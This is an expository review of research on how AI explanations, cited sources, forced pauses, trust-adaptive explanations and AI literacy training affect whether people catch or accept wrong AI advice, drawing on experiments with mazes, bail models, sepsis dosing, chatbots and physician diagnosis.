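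Eiband's team asked 30 people with an IT background to plan meals with a mock-up diet app for a fictional mother who wanted to lose weight and liked salad least of all. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered alternatives. One group saw no explanations. A second group read empty ones, such as a statement that the app required the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The third group read what the app calculated from those details and how certain the result was.

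| Out of 10 people in each group | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

With ten people in a group, a difference of four could be due to chance, and the researchers report only descriptive results. One of the supposedly empty explanations also promised that the mother would get the best result from the recommended meal, since the algorithm had calculated it. Some people may have chosen the salad because of that promise.

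The experiment measured trust and choices, but not accuracy, and it didn't separate right from wrong advice. Nobody could be certain the salad was a mistake, because the mother was willing to eat it if the alternatives would make a big difference to her weight. The most useful part of the study is its suggestion to compare real explanations with empty ones as well as with none. If a benefits office found that officers accepted just as many errors with "The system recommends rejection based on its analysis" as with a list of factors, it would know the factors weren't helping them catch errors.

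Empty or false reasons don't always increase agreement. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether a song was a winner or a loser in the Eurovision Song Contest. They tested "bogus" explanations, which sounded plausible but did not reflect how the AI worked. Participants tended to stick with their own intuition, and fewer of those given bogus explanations followed the AI. People may be harder to sway on subjects where they have strong opinions.

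An explanation can also make a system look worse than it is. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* that participants in an image-classification experiment underestimated the system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them, regardless of the accuracy they had seen in use. The experiment measured people's beliefs about accuracy, not their reliance on the system. It suggests that users judge a system partly by whether its explanations seem sensible, so they can distrust an accurate system or trust an inaccurate one.

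De Brito Duarte, Correia and colleagues (2023), in *AI Trust*, also varied the system's real accuracy. In their game, an AI advised 215 participants on whether each of 12 mushrooms was safe to eat. The AI was 96% accurate for some players and 60% accurate for others, and its advice came with factor weights, counterfactuals or no explanation. Explanations increased trust only under some conditions, and they affected trust less than the system's accuracy did. But when good performance was not guaranteed, explanations seemed to lead players to rely on the system too much.

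The researchers measured trust with questionnaires and reliance by the share of recommendations that players followed. That share combines right and wrong advice, so it doesn't show how often players accepted wrong advice. Players also found out after each mushroom whether they had chosen well, which may have helped them notice a poor system.

### Explanations that match the model but hide its reasons

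Developers often check an explanation by its fidelity, which is the share of cases in which its rules give the same output as the model. An explanation can have 100% fidelity and still give the wrong reasons.

Suppose a lender's model rejects every applicant born abroad. In the lender's records, all of these applicants have a credit history shorter than five years, and everyone else has a longer one. The explanation "the model rejects applicants with less than five years of credit history" matches every decision. Given this explanation, a manager might approve the model even if they would never approve one that used place of birth.

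In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) proved mathematically that such cases exist and then tested how people respond to them. They asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should use to advise judges on bail. The students most often wanted to exclude race and gender, and to include previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but ignored jail time and failures to appear. It was right in 83% of the cases set aside for testing.

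They also produced three explanations of this model, which each agreed with it in 97% to 99% of cases. Forty-one students each saw either the model's own rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail and missed court dates | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Yes | No | 9.1% |
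| Explanation with all four facts | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Explanation with none of the four | No | No | 70% |
| Explanation with only the acceptable facts | No | Yes | 88% |

Each row had only about ten students, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. The students were misled even though the researchers had told them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. The study measured trust in a model as a whole. The students received no advice on individual defendants, so we can't tell how often they would have followed right or wrong advice.

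The second row supports the case for explanations. When an explanation mentioned race and gender, nearly everyone refused to deploy the model, just as they did when they saw its actual rules. An explanation can therefore expose a fault if it mentions the fault and users know enough to object. Lakkaraju and Bastani left out race and gender on purpose, which most developers would not want to do. But software designed only to maximise fidelity could leave them out by accident, because an explanation that uses a closely related factor instead can match the model's predictions about as well.

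Another six students could question the model with an interactive tool, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one trusted the model. Six people are too few to measure an effect, but asking about a specific factor is a sensible precaution. An organisation can also change only the race recorded in a set of old files and see whether the outputs change. This shows whether the model uses race directly, but not whether it uses a stand-in such as address.

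### Detail that distracts from an unusual case

Even a completely accurate explanation can make errors harder to notice. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 lay participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model added up contributions from either two or eight features, such as floor area and number of bathrooms. Some participants saw the whole formula and others saw only the predicted price. The predictions were the same for everyone, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

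In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments and learned what each had sold for. For each of 12 new apartments, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. The last two were unusual in having more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high.

People who saw the two-feature formula were better at guessing what the model would predict. But their own estimates for the ordinary apartments were not significantly closer to the model's, although following it more closely would have made them more accurate. On the unusual apartments, which the researchers analysed separately, people who saw a formula corrected the model's errors less than people who didn't.

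Someone can understand a model and still miss its mistake. Suppose a formula for apartment prices adds $150,000 for each bathroom. A user can correctly confirm that three bathrooms add $450,000, but the formula doesn't account for a third bathroom adding much less value when there is only one bedroom. To notice that, she has to look at the apartment instead of the calculation.

The researchers suspected that the formula gave people too much to take in. In their last experiment, some participants also saw a note saying that the apartment had an unusual layout. For them, showing or hiding the formula made essentially no difference. The researchers then reanalysed their first two experiments and found that people who saw the full eight-feature formula had done worst at guessing the model's predictions, following them and estimating prices. They had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker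 evidence than the experiment with the note.

In another of the experiments, participants estimated the price before they saw the model. Those who could see the model's formula then corrected its mistakes better than similar participants had in the two earlier experiments, though other differences between the experiments may have contributed.

An experienced estate agent might have noticed the extra bathrooms without help. The participants also saw the model's whole formula, whereas many systems show only the few factors that mattered most. The result is therefore strongest as evidence against showing inexperienced users a model's full workings by default.

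### Fluent answers from chatbots

Chatbots usually explain their answers without being asked. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues think this is probably because people prefer detailed answers and developers often train language models on people's preferences. The researchers use "explanation" to mean any details that support an answer, whether or not they reflect how the model reached it.

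Kim's team first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer questions. Participants looked for sources and took it as a bad sign when an explanation contradicted itself. The researchers then tested these features in a preregistered experiment with 308 people. Participants answered difficult factual questions with the help of a fictional chatbot called Theta, whose responses the researchers had prepared using ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine. The responses varied in whether they were correct, whether they included an explanation and whether they linked to sources. Each participant saw responses of every kind.

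The experiment measured reliance, accuracy and confidence, with right and wrong responses analysed separately. Explanations increased reliance on both. Sources helped users tell right answers from wrong ones, increasing reliance on right answers, though less than explanations did, and reducing reliance on wrong ones.

A link can help because it takes the user to something the chatbot did not write. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it can also mislead. Earlier research found that AI search engines often gave inaccurate sources or made statements that their sources did not support, and people may treat a link as a sign of credibility without opening it. A developer who adds sources therefore needs to check that the sources support the answer.

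Participants relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself than when the explanation was consistent or absent. The contradictions arose naturally and were not randomly assigned, so the questions that produced them may have differed in other ways. If the result holds, making a chatbot more consistent without making it more accurate removes one of the few signs of error that users can see for themselves.

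People were also more confident in their own answers, and less likely to ask a follow-up question, when the response included an explanation, sources or both. Sources and explanations had opposite effects on reliance on wrong answers, so people's confidence did not reliably show whether the extra material had helped them.

These findings seem to conflict with the experiment by Cohen's team in which ChatGPT-5's written rationales helped students catch its mistakes on law school admission questions. Unlike most factual questions, an admission question contains all the information needed to test an argument. That difference can't fully explain the conflict, however, because written arguments led Bansal's participants to accept more errors on admission questions too.

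### Similar cases, factor weights and changes of mind

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* compared advice without an explanation to advice explained by factor weights, by examples, or by both. Its 274 participants answered before and after seeing the advice, so the researchers could count how often they changed their minds after right advice and after wrong advice. No style of explanation improved any form of reliance. Explanations that included examples were associated with more reliance on wrong advice, even though they seemed to make the model's predictions easier to understand.

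A similar case can make a prediction look reasonable without showing that it is right. Suppose a system predicts that an applicant will default and shows three past borrowers with the same income and debts who defaulted. If this applicant has just inherited enough money to repay everything, the examples are accurate but irrelevant. The researchers did not test this account, and the wider evidence on examples is mixed. They cite an image-classification study by Humer and colleagues in which examples helped people identify wrong advice. Developers therefore can't assume that examples will be either harmful or safe in a new task.

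Explanations may also lead people to see the system as responsible for the decision. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) examined this in an online experiment with 200 participants, who judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. They answered before and after seeing the AI's advice. About half also saw which of the car's features had most influenced the advice, as calculated with SHAP. The model was normally 98% accurate, but the researchers altered some of its inputs so that its advice was wrong half the time. Participants never found out which answers were correct.

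The study counted a change from a wrong to a right answer as helpful and the reverse as harmful. Across both groups, participants made an average of 0.6 helpful changes and 1.0 harmful ones. Afterwards, they rated how transparent and competent the AI was and how responsible it was for the outcome. Those who found it more transparent tended to rate it as more competent and more responsible, and participants who gave higher ratings for competence or responsibility tended to make more harmful changes.

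The paper concludes that explanations can encourage people to accept wrong advice through trust and a shift in responsibility. The comparison between randomly assigned groups only weakly supports this. The correlation between seeing explanations and making harmful changes was 0.105, and with 200 people a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance about one time in seven. The correlation for helpful changes was 0.039.

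The rest of the argument depends on ratings that participants gave after the task. People who had often followed the AI may have rated it as competent to justify doing so. Perceived transparency also had almost the same overall association with helpful changes as with harmful ones, which looks more like a general tendency to follow the AI than a particular tendency to accept its errors.

The setting also exaggerates the harm done by that tendency, because few organisations would use a system that is wrong half the time. The idea about responsibility should still be tested more directly, because a benefits officer who sees a rejection as the system's decision has less reason to check it.

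### Doctors facing unsafe recommendations

The clinical evidence doesn't suggest that explanations help professionals much, even though professionals may be better than lay participants at noticing bad reasons and have more cause to look for them. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) cite earlier research on tasks such as medical imaging in which explanations did not help physicians identify biased models. Their own study placed 38 intensive care physicians in a simulated hospital ward, with a mannequin as the patient, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse.

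Each physician treated six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. For each one, they chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, saw a recommendation they believed came from an AI, and then chose again. They also said whether they would stop the recommended treatment if a machine were about to give it automatically. The researchers had written all the recommendations. Four of the six, including the first, were safe, and the other two were for extremely high or low doses.

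The screen showed four types of explanation with each recommendation:

- a sentence on how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives
- the predicted effect of the change in dose on the patient's short-term risk of death
- the five facts about the patient that had weighed most
- the three past cases that had most influenced the system during its training

Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones, a discrimination of 54 percentage points. That is much better than in most experiments with lay participants, but about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations would still have reached a patient.

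The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 92%, which also counts physicians who didn't stop the unsafe treatment but asked for a senior opinion. Asking for one would probably prevent harm in a real hospital. But the 92% figure overstates how often physicians recognised the danger, because they also asked for a senior opinion in 36% of the cases with safe advice. Junior physicians asked 70% of the time, compared with 28% for senior physicians, so the higher figure depends partly on a senior colleague being available.

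Eye-tracking glasses produced usable data for 19 of the physicians. They looked at the AI's screen more often when the recommendation was unsafe, averaging 960 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) compared with 700 when it was safe. They did not look significantly more at the explanations, and they did not go back to the patient's chart or monitor more often. They seem to have recognised an unsafe dose from the dose itself, perhaps by comparing it with what they had just prescribed.

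Festor and colleagues therefore question whether explanations can protect patients from unsafe advice. Explanations might matter more for subtle errors, though, since an intensive care physician may not need one to see that an extreme dose is dangerous. The study had no comparison group without explanations, so it can't show whether they helped or did harm. It also had eye-tracking data from only 19 people, so it could have missed a modest difference in attention.

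The study measured reliance on safe and unsafe advice separately. It could not measure accuracy in the usual sense, because doctors don't agree on a single correct dose for sepsis, but it recorded how far the physicians changed their own prescriptions. After unsafe advice, they changed the dose of the blood-pressure drug by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. They changed the fluid dose less after unsafe advice, by 40 millilitres an hour compared with 80.

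These averages include physicians who would have let the unsafe treatment through, but a physician who stops it can also be influenced by it. Suppose a physician would give a dose of 0.10 and the system recommends 0.50. She refuses to let a machine give 0.50, but moves a fifth of the way towards it and prescribes 0.18, nearly double her original dose. An evaluator who recorded only whether she stopped the recommendation would count this as a success.

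## Explanations and procedures that help users check

A benefits officer who receives a recommendation can accept it, check it or work out the answer herself. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) argues that people make this choice by weighing effort against reward, mostly unconsciously. On this view, explanations have rarely reduced over-reliance because checking them takes about as much effort as doing the task. For instance, on the law school admission questions that Bansal's team used, reading the AI's argument was about as much work as reading the passage.

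*You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) describes a related theoretical argument by Fok and Weld (2023) that explanations improve appropriate reliance only when users can verify from them whether the AI is right. Factor weights usually don't make this possible, because they add up even when the estimate is wrong. A link to the date in the tenancy agreement would let users check an AI's answer about when a tenancy began.

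### When a check is worth the time

Suppose a system's advice is wrong in 10% of cases, a check catches 60% of the errors, and each error costs the officer ten minutes of rework. On average, a check then saves her

0.10 × 0.60 × 10 = 0.6 minutes,

or 36 seconds. If she acts on these costs, she will skip a check that takes two minutes and do one that takes 20 seconds. The table compares her options, assuming that she never rejects right advice after checking it and that she makes as many errors as the system when she works alone.

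| Option | Time spent on the case | Expected rework | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the advice | 0 | 1.0 minute | 1.0 minute |
| Check it in 20 seconds | 0.3 minutes | 0.4 minutes | 0.7 minutes |
| Check it in two minutes | 2.0 minutes | 0.4 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| Decide alone in five minutes | 5.0 minutes | 1.0 minute | 6.0 minutes |

An explanation can make checking more attractive by shortening the check or by exposing more errors. In this case shortening the check matters more, because even a check that caught every error would save only one minute of rework, and she would still skip it if it took two.

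Whether she checks also depends on how often she thinks the system is wrong. If she thinks it is wrong in only 2% of cases, a check will seem worth about seven seconds of her time, and she will skip the 20-second check as well. If a low confidence score marks cases in which the advice is wrong 40% of the time, checking one of those cases is worth 2.4 minutes, which is longer than even the slow check takes.

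The ten minutes are also only her own loss. An applicant she wrongly refuses may lose weeks of rent. If the total harm from an error is equivalent to 200 minutes of work, a check is worth 12 minutes. The office should then want her to do the two-minute check, even though she has good reason to skip it. A better explanation can narrow this gap by making the check quicker, and a manager can do so by allowing time for checks.

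### Five experiments with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account on 731 American crowdworkers, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone had been in pilot studies. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route always went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake. Participants practised with feedback but got none during the test.

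The first experiment varied the size of the maze. Without a highlighted route, people accepted more wrong suggestions in medium mazes (25 × 25 squares) than in small ones (10 × 10). Highlighting the route made no clear difference in either size, although the researchers had expected it to help in medium mazes. In large mazes (50 × 50), highlighting reduced over-reliance and, in an exploratory analysis, also made people more accurate. Checking a route takes almost as long as solving a small maze, but much less time than solving a large one.

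In the second experiment, some participants read the route as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right", and had to trace it on the maze themselves. They accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the highlighted route, in both medium and large mazes. An exploratory comparison found no difference between written directions and no explanation. This is strong evidence that people accept fewer wrong suggestions when the suggestions are easier to check, because the directions and the highlighting described the same route and differed mainly in how much work checking took.

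A third, exploratory experiment made the mistakes in the large mazes even more obvious. For 16 people, the highlighting stopped where the route hit a wall, which was not clearly better than ordinary highlighting. For another 15, the route turned blue after crossing the wall, and none of them accepted a wrong suggestion. This shows that people will reject advice when they can see at a glance that it is wrong. But the software could turn the route blue only because it had already detected that the route crossed a wall. A developer who can detect errors that reliably should correct the advice before anyone sees it.

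In the fourth experiment, each of 114 participants solved large mazes for a bonus of one cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was higher. Over-reliance again fell when the route was highlighted, and the estimated effect of highlighting was more than twice that of the bonus (2.47 compared with 0.93 in the statistical models). Employers may therefore reduce over-reliance more by making errors easier to see than by rewarding people for finding them, although a 50-cent bonus is weak evidence of how people would respond to the stakes in a hospital or a court.

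Finally, 76 people could earn 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion, or fewer credits for solving it with an explanation as well. The researchers adjusted the lower payment to find how much each person would give up for the explanation. On average, people gave up about 17 credits more for a highlighted route in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions. They valued explanations more when they saved more effort, as the account predicts. However, this doesn't show that they wanted to catch errors, because people might give up just as many credits for an explanation that let them finish sooner without checking anything.

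The experiments also tested whether the effect of explanations differs with a person's "need for cognition", or how much they enjoy demanding mental work. The planned test, in large mazes, found no such difference. An exploratory analysis of the medium mazes suggested that people who enjoy such work gained least from the highlighted route, perhaps because they would have checked the suggestion anyway.

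Explanations work unusually well for mazes because people can check the AI's route against the walls. A route that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves the answer right, while one that crosses a wall proves the AI's reasoning wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that highlighted words, image regions and factor weights give no such proof. The explanations in their study were also perfect by design, and real systems often produce worse ones.

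### Decisions with no obvious answer

The experiment by Zhang and colleagues found what looks like the opposite pattern. Explanations reduced over-reliance on easy decisions but not on hard ones. The 200 participants read short biographies and decided whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. A simple text classifier suggested an occupation for each, and about half of the participants also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the suggestion. Each participant saw 14 right suggestions and five wrong ones.

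Zhang's team defined a decision as hard if people disagreed about the answer when they had no AI. A longer maze takes more work but still has one clear solution, whereas a careful reader can be unsure which occupation a biography describes. Suppose the biography is of someone who sees patients in a clinic, runs a laboratory and lectures to medical students. Highlights on "patients" and "clinic" show why the system chose "physician", but they don't help a reader who was already undecided between physician and professor.

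The results fit this reasoning. Participants accepted more wrong suggestions as decisions became harder. On the easiest biographies, people who saw highlights accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who didn't, but this advantage shrank and then disappeared as difficulty rose. The trend suggests that highlights might increase over-reliance on the hardest decisions. Even on easy decisions with highlights, participants chose a wrong answer more often when the AI suggested it than when they had no AI.

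The evidence is not strong, though. The effect of highlights changed with the difficulty of the decision, but this result was only just significant (p = 0.039), and the corresponding result for accuracy was not (p = 0.118). The researchers had not expected the benefit they found. They had predicted that explanations would make no difference on easy decisions and would increase over-reliance on hard ones. The benefit also depends on only 14 biographies with wrong advice.

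The two sets of experiments suggest that an explanation is most useful when a task is laborious but the user can recognise the right answer, or the mistake, once she sees it. The results are not fully consistent, because highlighting helped with easy biographies but not with small mazes. Perhaps people made so few errors in the small mazes that there was little over-reliance to reduce.

Many decisions that organisations want AI to support, such as difficult diagnoses, are hard in the same way as the biographies. For these, Zhang and colleagues suggest giving users information about the case or the field instead of the model. They cite researchers who added references to medical literature to recommendations, as a colleague might, and others who explained a cardiac diagnosis with a diagram of the patient's heart murmur. Doctors can judge such material using what they already know.

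### Explanations that point to evidence

A trivia tournament provides some evidence on explanations of this kind from language models. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced players who competed in teams with 16 AI systems, built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On some questions, the players agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AI systems, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and then gave a final answer. The players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. An AI picked at random from the two would have been right 59.4% of the time.

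Players abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. In one case, a system with 95% confidence agreed with the players' answer, and another with 80% confidence gave a different one. The players correctly switched to the second system's answer because its explanation cited the text of the question.

A cited clue is easy to check, since the player can look at the question and see whether it fits. But the researchers did not assign these explanations at random. A system that cites clues accurately may also be better overall or have had an easier question, and Gor and colleagues say that their design cannot establish cause. The 12% also concerns players who gave up their own mistakes, so it is evidence about under-reliance. Players in this tournament rarely gave up a right answer for a wrong one, so there was little over-reliance for explanations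 to prevent.

The study also found that the features that predicted correct answers were mostly different from those that attracted players. Answers were more likely to be right when their explanations showed an understanding of the question and reasoned coherently. Players were drawn to surface features, such as quotation marks and wording similar to the question's. Only grounding in evidence was among the six best predictors of both correctness and players' choices. A developer could therefore win users' trust by adding quotations that prove nothing, so the quoted passage needs to settle the question.

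An observer who coded recordings of the matches attributed only 4.4% of the teams' revisions to explanations, compared with 54.8% to agreement between AI systems and 35.0% to the players' own knowledge.

### Making people stop and think

Organisations can also change the procedure so that users think before they accept advice. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing functions. Three common ones are:

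- **Deciding first:** the user gives an answer before she sees the advice.
- **Waiting:** the advice, the explanation or the button to continue appears only after a delay.
- **Asking:** the user sees the advice only if she requests it.

Each procedure affects the officer's time differently. If she has to decide first, she can compare her answer with the system's in seconds, but she loses most of the time the system was supposed to save. If she has to wait ten seconds before moving on, she can use them to check without losing any more time. In the earlier example, that raises the longest worthwhile check from 36 seconds to 46, but she will still skip one that takes two minutes. If she has to ask for advice, she can handle simple cases alone, but she may not ask when she is confident and wrong.

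*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested forcing functions. As Vasconcelos and colleagues summarise it, these procedures reduced over-reliance compared with simple explanations, but people also followed less of the right advice. Participants performed best under the procedures they liked and trusted least. An organisation that chooses the design its staff prefer may therefore pick the one that catches the fewest errors. It also can't ignore their dislike, because staff who resent a procedure may look for a way round it.

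Other evidence on deciding first is mixed. In the re-arrest experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, deciding first brought people's overall reliance on the algorithm closer to the right level but did not help them choose when to rely on it. Deciding first can also lead people to defend their initial answer. In the trivia tournament, when the players' first answer was wrong, one of the two AI systems agreed with it and the other gave the right answer, the players failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time.

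More elaborate prompts to reflect have not clearly helped. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, gave 108 people AI advice on planning meals for diabetes. Neither asking them for feedback nor having the AI pose questions about its suggestion significantly improved their decisions. With only 18 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a useful effect.

### Changing the explanation with the user's trust

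If a procedure takes time and makes users reject correct advice, it may be better to apply it only when they are likely to make mistakes. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, used people's reported trust to decide when to apply such procedures. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence score, gave a final answer and learned the correct one. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

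Doctors' trust in the AI predicted how they responded when they disagreed with it. When their trust was high, they switched to 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its right diagnoses, compared with 40% when their trust was higher. All of them had made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, so deciding first did not by itself prevent either kind of error.

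The researchers then varied the explanations according to participants' trust. When trust was 4 or lower, participants saw a supporting explanation, which argued for the AI's answer. When it was above 8, they saw a counter-explanation, which gave one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong. GPT-4o, a language model, wrote both kinds. The table shows the range of improvements over no explanation across three settings: science questions with a well-calibrated AI, science questions with an overconfident AI, and diagnosis.

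| | Supporting explanation when trust was low | Counter-explanation when trust was high |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in the targeted error | Under-reliance: 13–31% | Over-reliance: 10–23% |
| Reduction in total inappropriate reliance | 9–38% | 19–36% |
| Improvement in final accuracy | 10–19% | 8–20% |

The "up to 38%" reduction in inappropriate reliance reported in the paper's abstract is the largest of six results, and the smallest is 9%. All six cover only cases where trust was low or high and the user initially disagreed with the AI, so the improvement across all of a user's decisions would be smaller. It is also unclear from the text whether the percentages are relative reductions or percentage points.

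In a later experiment in the same paper, 60 people answered science questions with help from Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024. Half of them saw explanations chosen according to their trust. When participants had low or high trust and disagreed with the model, their final accuracy was 67.8% with these explanations and 58.4% without them. Total inappropriate reliance, which is the rate of accepting wrong advice plus the rate of rejecting right advice, fell from 83.5% to 68.2%. Discrimination, which is 100 minus that total, rose from 16.5 to 31.8 points.

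The timing of explanations seemed to matter as much as their content. Doctors' accuracy fell when they saw supporting explanations for every problem. Showing counter-explanations for every problem had smaller benefits, and people who highly trusted the overconfident AI did worse with them than those who saw no explanations. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people examine explanations less closely when they see them constantly.

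Part of the benefit may have come from waiting. Participants couldn't give a final answer until 15 seconds after a supporting explanation appeared, and no group waited that long without one. In a separate test, a ten-second pause after the advice reduced inappropriate reliance when trust was high. Showing the message "The AI is thinking..." for ten seconds before the advice didn't help when trust was low. A pause is much easier to introduce than a second set of explanations, but an officer with 60 cases a day would spend ten minutes waiting if each pause lasted ten seconds.

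Few workplaces could copy the method unchanged, because participants rated their trust after every decision and learned the right answer immediately. The researchers tried to estimate trust from the record of people's decisions and the AI's performance, but none of their methods reliably identified when trust was low or high. High trust can also be appropriate. If a system is much more accurate than its users, they might reject good advice when given reasons to doubt it.

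### Which error, to whom and in how many seconds

A designer can judge a proposed explanation by asking which error it would expose, who would notice the error and how long that would take. The table applies these questions to a system that recommends rejecting a benefits application. The times are guesses, and an organisation would have to replace them with measurements.

| Explanation | Error it could expose | Who would notice | Time needed |
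|---|---|---|---|
| The income figure, next to the line of the payslip it came from | The system misread the payslip | Any officer | 5 seconds |
| The rule the system applied, with a link to its text | The rule is out of date or doesn't cover this applicant | An officer who knows the rules | 1 minute |
| "Savings had the greatest influence on this result" | The model gives savings too much weight | An analyst with data on many cases | Hours |
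| A paragraph arguing for rejection | A false statement or a gap in the argument | An officer who reads the whole file | 10 minutes |

If a check is worth no more than 36 seconds of their time, officers will regularly use only the first of these. The designer could reserve the second for cases with low confidence scores, where a minute's work is worthwhile, and send the third to the team that maintains the model.

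Answering the first question requires a list of the errors the system actually makes. If it reads payslips accurately but misjudges people with irregular earnings, showing the officer one correctly copied payslip will reassure her about an error the system doesn't make. She would need to see the past 12 months of income side by side. This would take a few seconds longer and show her that the month the system used was not typical.

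## Teaching users about AI in general

An explanation helps a benefits officer only with the system that produced it. If she also drafts letters with a chatbot, and gets a different chatbot next year, nobody can list in advance all the errors she may meet. AI literacy training is meant to prepare her for errors nobody has described to her. European law requires employers to support such learning, but it doesn't specify which courses work.

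### What the courses contain

Most courses that researchers have tested cover how language models produce text, how to write a good prompt and how to judge the answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that courses should also correct specific misconceptions. For instance, many users don't know that a language model's explanations can be inconsistent or fail to reflect how it reached its answer. The paper also recommends explaining in plain terms what test results should lead users to expect, because everyday users can't tell what a score of 85% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, means for their own questions.

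School lessons on machine learning often lack depth. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, cite a review of 126 school activities on the subject. Almost 60% of the entries on supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, were at the most superficial levels, such as pressing buttons in a ready-made tool. Haritz and colleagues argue that people who don't know how a system works have no principled basis for deciding when to rely on it, so schools should make calibrated trust an explicit goal. In a unit they propose, pupils sort animal cards, draw their sorting rules as a decision tree and then program the rules.

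This argument is theoretical and includes no experiment on whether such a unit changes how much anyone relies on AI. A pupil who has built a decision tree may understand why it classifies a bat as a bird, but she won't know from that when a chatbot has invented a court case.

### From knowledge to a correct override

A course on AI can prevent an error only if the user knows that systems make this kind of error, suspects one at the right moment, checks the answer, and replaces it with a correct one.

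Suppose a chatbot gives an officer 100 wrong answers. She knows about the kind of failure involved in 90 of them, but suspects something in only 40% of those, which leaves 36. She checks 70% of the answers she suspects, and 80% of her checks lead her to the right answer. She therefore corrects

100 × 0.90 × 0.40 × 0.70 × 0.80 ≈ 20 errors.

The user would correct about 22 mistakes if a course taught her about every kind of failure and changed nothing else, but about 40 if it taught her nothing new and doubled how often she became suspicious at the right moment. Courses that mainly teach facts may therefore achieve little with people who already know that AI makes mistakes.

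In the *Misplaced Trust* experiment, participants followed an incorrect recommendation from the system even though they could usually do the task correctly without it, saw information that pointed to very low confidence in that recommendation, and had the expertise to understand that information. However, they rejected wrong recommendations more often than right ones, so their knowledge was of some use.

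Facts about what AI can't do also go out of date. One article on consultants who used GPT-4 in 2023 gives basic maths as an example of a task that is difficult for some language models. Someone who learned that as a general rule would now reject many correct answers.

### Trained doctors and planted errors

Qazi and colleagues ran a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan from June to August 2025 (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All of the physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

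The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written patient cases. They could consult a ChatGPT-4o recommendation for each case, along with conventional reference sources, but they didn't have to use it. The researchers randomly chose 22 doctors to receive the recommendations as ChatGPT had written them. For the other 22, they put errors into three of the six recommendations. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. The main score rewarded plausible diagnoses, appropriate evidence for and against them, and good next steps.

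| | Sound recommendations | Errors in three of six | Adjusted gap (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy (main score) | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Cases with the right top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The intervals are those in the preprint. The adjusted gaps come from a statistical model and are somewhat larger than the differences between the averages.

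These figures cover all six cases, but only three had flawed recommendations. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the doctors with flawed advice got the top diagnosis right in about 62% of the flawed cases, compared with about 90% for doctors who had sound advice. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so some may have avoided the errors by not seeing the advice, and the effect on those who did see it was probably larger than the average.

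The trial shows that doctors remain vulnerable to wrong advice after 20 hours of training, even when they are free to ignore it. It can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken it. Untrained doctors might also have lost 14 points, or they might have lost 25, in which case the training would have reduced the loss by 11 points. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to training or no training, then give half of each group flawed recommendations.

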